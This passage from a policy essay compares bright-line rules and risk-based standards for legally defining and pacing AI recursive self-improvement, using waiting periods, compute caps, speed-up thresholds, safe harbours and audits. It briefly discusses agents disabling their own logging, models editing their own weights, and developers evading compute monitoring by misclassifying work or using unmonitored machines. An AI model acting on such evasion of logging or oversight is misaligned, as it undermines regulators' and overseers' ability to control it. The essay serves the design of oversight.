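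Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer can check whether a model is more than 60 days old, but she would need a lawyer to tell her whether a script "greatly accelerates" AI research. Rather than consult one, she might ignore the question or drop the work.

Kaplow separates this question of timing from how detailed the law is, since a rule can be long and complicated and a standard can be short. An agency can also judge the risk of a project before it starts, as Khanna's bill would require. The developer then gets a definite answer in advance, as with a rule, but has to wait for it.

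### Why every rule covers some of the wrong cases

A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but some 15-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this example to argue that every rule is a generalisation, and so is likely to be over- and under-inclusive. A generalisation becomes a rule when officials follow it even in cases where it gives the wrong result. The age limit would only be a rule of thumb if a police officer could ignore it whenever a teenager seemed sensible.

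Careful drafting can't completely solve this. Schauer points out that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail in a situation its drafters didn't imagine. For example, a law written in 2025 to cover training algorithms could have missed the November 2026 experiments in which models edited their own weights without a training algorithm.

People usually defend rules by saying they make the law predictable. Schauer thinks people often overstate this and gives two other reasons, one of which is that officials who judge case by case also make mistakes. A rule that gets six cases in a thousand wrong may be better than letting officials decide and get ten wrong, even if a sensible person could see that the six were mistakes.

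The harm each mistake does matters as well as the number of mistakes. Suppose a bright line would wrongly delay 50 harmless projects and miss one dangerous one, while expert reviewers would wrongly delay 10 and miss two. Count each delayed harmless project as one unit of harm. If missing a dangerous project is 10 times as bad, the reviewers do better, with 30 units against 60. If it is 100 times as bad, the bright line does better, with 150 against 210. The two are equal at 40 times. Nobody has real figures like these for AI, and a badly placed line could easily miss more dangerous projects than the reviewers would.

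Schauer's other reason is that rules determine who has power. An officer enforcing a 55-mile-an-hour limit only has to measure speed, but an officer told to "ensure safe driving" also decides what counts as safe. In the pathogen rules, the phrase "reasonably anticipated" gave similar power to funding agency staff. A risk-based AI law would give it to a regulator, or to developers if the regulator relied on their own assessments.

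Rules need not be absolute. Schauer thinks American judges often treat a rule as a presumption, which they follow unless they see a very strong reason not to. An AI law could do the same, for instance by imposing a waiting period that an agency could waive only in exceptional cases.

### Few developers, fast change and irreversible harm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that conditions in the AI industry favour this kind of flexible requirement over precise ones, because the technology changes quickly, nobody understands it well, and the few companies involved have the expertise and money to make the argument. It also suggests that regulators add specific rules in some cases.

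The small number of developers makes a vague standard less burdensome. A regulator can meet every frontier company, whereas the 2026 pathogen policy requires every life scientist who applies for a federal grant to interpret the definition. But standards normally become clearer as officials decide more cases, and a handful of developers will produce few cases. A decision about a 2026 model may also be a poor guide to a 2028 one, so the standard might never become clear.

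Fast change makes fixed numbers obsolete, which favours a standard. Irreversible harm favours deciding in advance, since a fine is of little use once a company has lost control of a model. These considerations conflict most when a developer is about to use a new model to build its successor. Officials know too little to write a detailed rule for this step, but they may be too late if they wait to learn more. They could review the project before it starts or impose a simple delay, even though the delay will sometimes be pointless.

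### The case for a bright line

With a bright line, developers know what they may do, and a regulator can enforce the rule without first settling disputes about the future of AI. A good example is the waiting period proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for legislation (Amodei, 2026). A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from routine efficiency gains to models that build their successors without human understanding, and offers the wait as a principled way to draw a line between them.

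An inspector can count days, but under the proposal she must still decide which models are "significantly" more capable and what work improves a successor. The length of the wait also matters more than how easy it is to check. In modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These median estimates are uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

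Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days. Lifland is less critical, partly because the company will get practice at waiting. But in his group's model, some easily checked limits achieve little. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

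Bright lines should also leave less room for self-serving judgement. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping "capabilities" research and development at 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, a company without a cap uses 66% for this work, so the cap would cut it by more than three-quarters. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Companies would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify.

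Classifying work still requires judgement. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models even slightly more capable, including generating training data and running agents that support the research, but admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. They accept a fuzzier boundary because they want to allow safety work and outside access to models, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use very little computing as negligible.

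A company could still interpret the categories loosely without lying outright. In the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worry most about companies misclassifying capabilities work or doing it on outside computers. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

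Bright lines may be most valuable in agreements between countries. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to analyse how one party should decide whether to start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same choice. Each has more reason to hold back if it can see the other doing so. Two governments could agree more easily on a number of chips or days than on whether a model posed an "unacceptable" risk.

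But counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research needs verified records of how companies use their computing. Otherwise a developer could obey the limit on the computers that inspectors monitor and break it elsewhere. Waiting periods have the same problem, since a foreign inspector may not know that an unreleased model exists. A bright line would make it easier for countries to check each other's compliance, but checking would still be difficult.

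### The case for judging the risk

A risk-based definition can cover equally dangerous results in the same way, however a developer produces them. The developer cannot escape it by calling a new model an update, storing an agent's new skills in notes instead of weights, or having a rival's model write the code.

No fixed number seems likely to mark the start of a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theoretical threshold, much like *r* = 1 in the economists' model, above which AI progress speeds itself up. Crossing it would depend on how many easy discoveries remain as well as on how intelligent the AI is, so a modest model with easy discoveries left to make might cross it when a more capable model without them might not.

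Some AI researchers have the same doubts about bright lines. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 14 of 25 researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but they were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear.

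The best reply is that a regulator cannot base a rule on risk when nobody knows how to estimate that risk. Conitzer argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. A developer that can't avoid the rule by renaming a project can still describe its risk as low. This is harder to spot than renaming, because the regulator may have no better way to check the estimate than the developer had to make it.

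Lifland accepts that disputed judgements about risk seem unavoidable at present. He still wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and internal use, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. He thinks a cap on computing is more promising than blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. But his first choice is to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown.

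### Five activities under three definitions

Running the same work through different definitions shows how much depends on the wording. The comparison uses these three:

- a capacity test, which bans any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, as in the Sanders and Casar bill;
- a cap of 15% on the share of computing spent on capabilities work, counted roughly as Larsen and Dean propose;
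- a speed-up threshold, which applies once a company is improving its models twice as fast as before AI contributed much.

The first four activities take place at an imaginary frontier developer, and the same advanced model does the AI's part in each. In this example, the model has the banned capacity, as the bill's sponsors believe today's best models do. The developer already uses 12% of its computing for other capabilities work. An evaluator estimates its speed-up at 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, as in METR's analysis of Anthropic's test scores. The fifth activity takes place at a university.

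Most of the activities use very little computing. Suppose the agent-designed run trains a model with 500 billion weights, needs about 1.2 × 10^26 calculations, and takes 10% of the developer's computing for the quarter. Writing a token takes roughly two calculations per weight, so a model of the same size uses 2 × 10^23 calculations to write 0.2 trillion tokens of fine-tuning data. That is one six-hundredth of the calculations in the run, and about 0.02% of the quarter's computing.

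| Activity | Likely concern | Capacity test | 15% computing cap | Twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses a coding assistant on training code | Low | Banned | Counts, but adds almost nothing | Unclear |
| A model writes most of the fine-tuning data | Moderate | Banned | Counts, but adds only about 0.02% | Unclear |
| An agent rewrites its scaffold overnight | Low to moderate | Banned | Counts if the agent does AI research, but adds very little | Unclear |
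| An agent designs a successor's training run and a human approves it | High | Banned | Over the cap, at 22% | Unclear |
| A university repeats the loop on a small open model | Low | Probably allowed for now | Depends on whether the cap covers universities | Depends on whether the threshold covers universities |

The capacity test applies to the model, whatever anyone does with it, so it gives the same answer for all four of the developer's activities. It treats the engineer's afternoon of debugging the same as the agent designing a successor. If a court decided that the model could not "automate" research because people still chose the projects, and that it did not "greatly" accelerate research either, all four activities would become legal.

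The cap distinguishes the training run from the rest only because the run is large, and it would do so even if human engineers had designed every detail. The developer could also comply by keeping the agent's run and cancelling most of its other capabilities work, including experiments designed by people, which would increase AI's role in the remaining research. If the agent designed a reinforcement learning run that used only 2% of the developer's computing, the total would be 14%, within the cap, even if that run added a more dangerous ability.

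The speed-up threshold depends on the whole company's progress. An estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of two, but the true figure could easily be above two. If the regulator decided that the company had crossed the threshold, the company would face the same duties whether the agent's training run or better coding tools had caused the acceleration. The threshold is a sensible basis for watching a company more closely, but a poor one for deciding which project to stop.

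The university example shows what can go wrong without a minimum size. If the cap covered every organisation, a laboratory that used all eight of its GPUs for the experiment would be devoting 100% of its computing to capabilities work. If it had never tried to improve the model before, its previous rate of progress would be zero, so any improvement would exceed the speed-up threshold. The bill's capacity test applies to everyone, but it probably wouldn't cover the university's experiment for now because the small model cannot do much AI research. The same experiment on a better open model could be a crime in a few years.

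The human approval of the successor's training run makes no difference under any of the definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who describes self-improvement as autonomous should specify how much people are involved, and where. A lawmaker worried about closed loops would need to add a test of human involvement, such as whether the person who approved the run had read the agent's plan and could have refused it.

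### Mixed designs

Lawmakers can use different kinds of definition in different parts of the rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific AI safety requirements should be in legislation, regulations and voluntary standards. It applies its questions to nine practices listed by the British government, and calls the method "a rather coarse tool". The approach is still useful, because a statute could specify who must report while an agency decided what to do about each report. Five designs of this kind could each repair one weakness in the pathogen rules, though each would leave another in place.

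Congress could ban a short list of acts and send other worrying work to reviewers. The list might include letting an agent disable its own logging, or deploying a new version of a frontier model without human approval. A court wouldn't need to define recursive self-improvement to decide whether either had happened, which would avoid much of the kind of argument Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci had over terms. But developers might still decide which of their other projects reviewers saw, much as agencies did when they referred only four projects to the HHS review group.

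The statute should also let an agency add to the list, because judges might excuse a harmless act that is on it but hesitate to punish a dangerous one that Congress had left off. A similar difference appears in Schauer's example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule, where letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a smaller use of power than extending the rule to bears and pigs.

Safe harbours, by contrast, treat certain conduct as compliant, so people who stay within them don't have to worry about the rest of the definition. Lawmakers could protect work on models trained with fewer than 10^23 calculations, or coding help from a model that has been on sale for at least 90 days. Either could protect the university, and the second would often protect the engineer. These safe harbours would depend on facts about a model's size or age, whereas the pathogen exemptions for vaccines and surveillance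 depended on how scientists described the purpose of their work.

A safe harbour does not fix the moving baseline. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every year, then after three years a model just below the computing limit could match one that needs eight times as much computing today. Experiments that were harmless when Congress wrote the exemption could become risky and still be exempt.

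Regulation may be more efficient if a bright line determines what developers must report and a risk assessment determines how the regulator responds. For example, developers might have to notify a regulator before every training run above 10^26 calculations, and the regulator would look closely at the few that seemed dangerous. If five developers each started six such runs a year, the regulator would receive 30 notices. A notice about a harmless run would create some unnecessary paperwork, but it would not stop the research.

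Amodei's proposed legislation combines the approaches in a similar way. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could then block training or use that posed an "unacceptable risk", through a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. This trigger for assessment would partly solve the forecasting problem, because nobody would have to predict a dangerous result before a case reached the regulator, but the government would still have to predict one before blocking anything.

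A trigger based on large runs would miss changes that take little compute, such as an agent's edit to a model's weights. This would leave a gap like the one for privately funded pathogen research. The disclosures Dean and Larsen propose would narrow the gap. Companies would log all their jobs, report perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the work they had classified as non-capabilities.

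Scheduled revision deals more directly with the moving baseline. US officials and their advisers produced seven pathogen definitions between 2012 and 2026, or one about every 28 months. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 16-fold in 28 months. With a revision every six months, it would grow by about 80% between versions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that regulators could turn good practices from earlier safety cases into precise rules for later systems of similar capability, and keep flexible requirements for the most advanced ones.

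Each revision takes work, though, gives companies another chance to lobby, and could reopen arguments about what the terms mean. Officials missed the deadline for replacing the 2024 pathogen policy by more than ten months, so a law should specify what happens if an AI regulator is late. Keeping the old limit in force would at least avoid a period with no rule. Tightening the limit automatically would give companies a reason to want the revision finished on time.

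Finally, a legislature could have an outside body classify disputed cases. This would address the conflict of interest developers have when they judge their own work, provided the body could choose which projects to examine. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The body could also publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, which would gradually make a vague standard clearer to other developers.

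An outside body's forecasts would not be accurate just because it was independent. Even after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the company's speed-up. An outside body could more reliably check whether the people who approved an agent's work understood it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes audits for this purpose. An auditor could ask the person who approved a successor's training run to explain what the agent had changed and why, and delay the run if that person could not.
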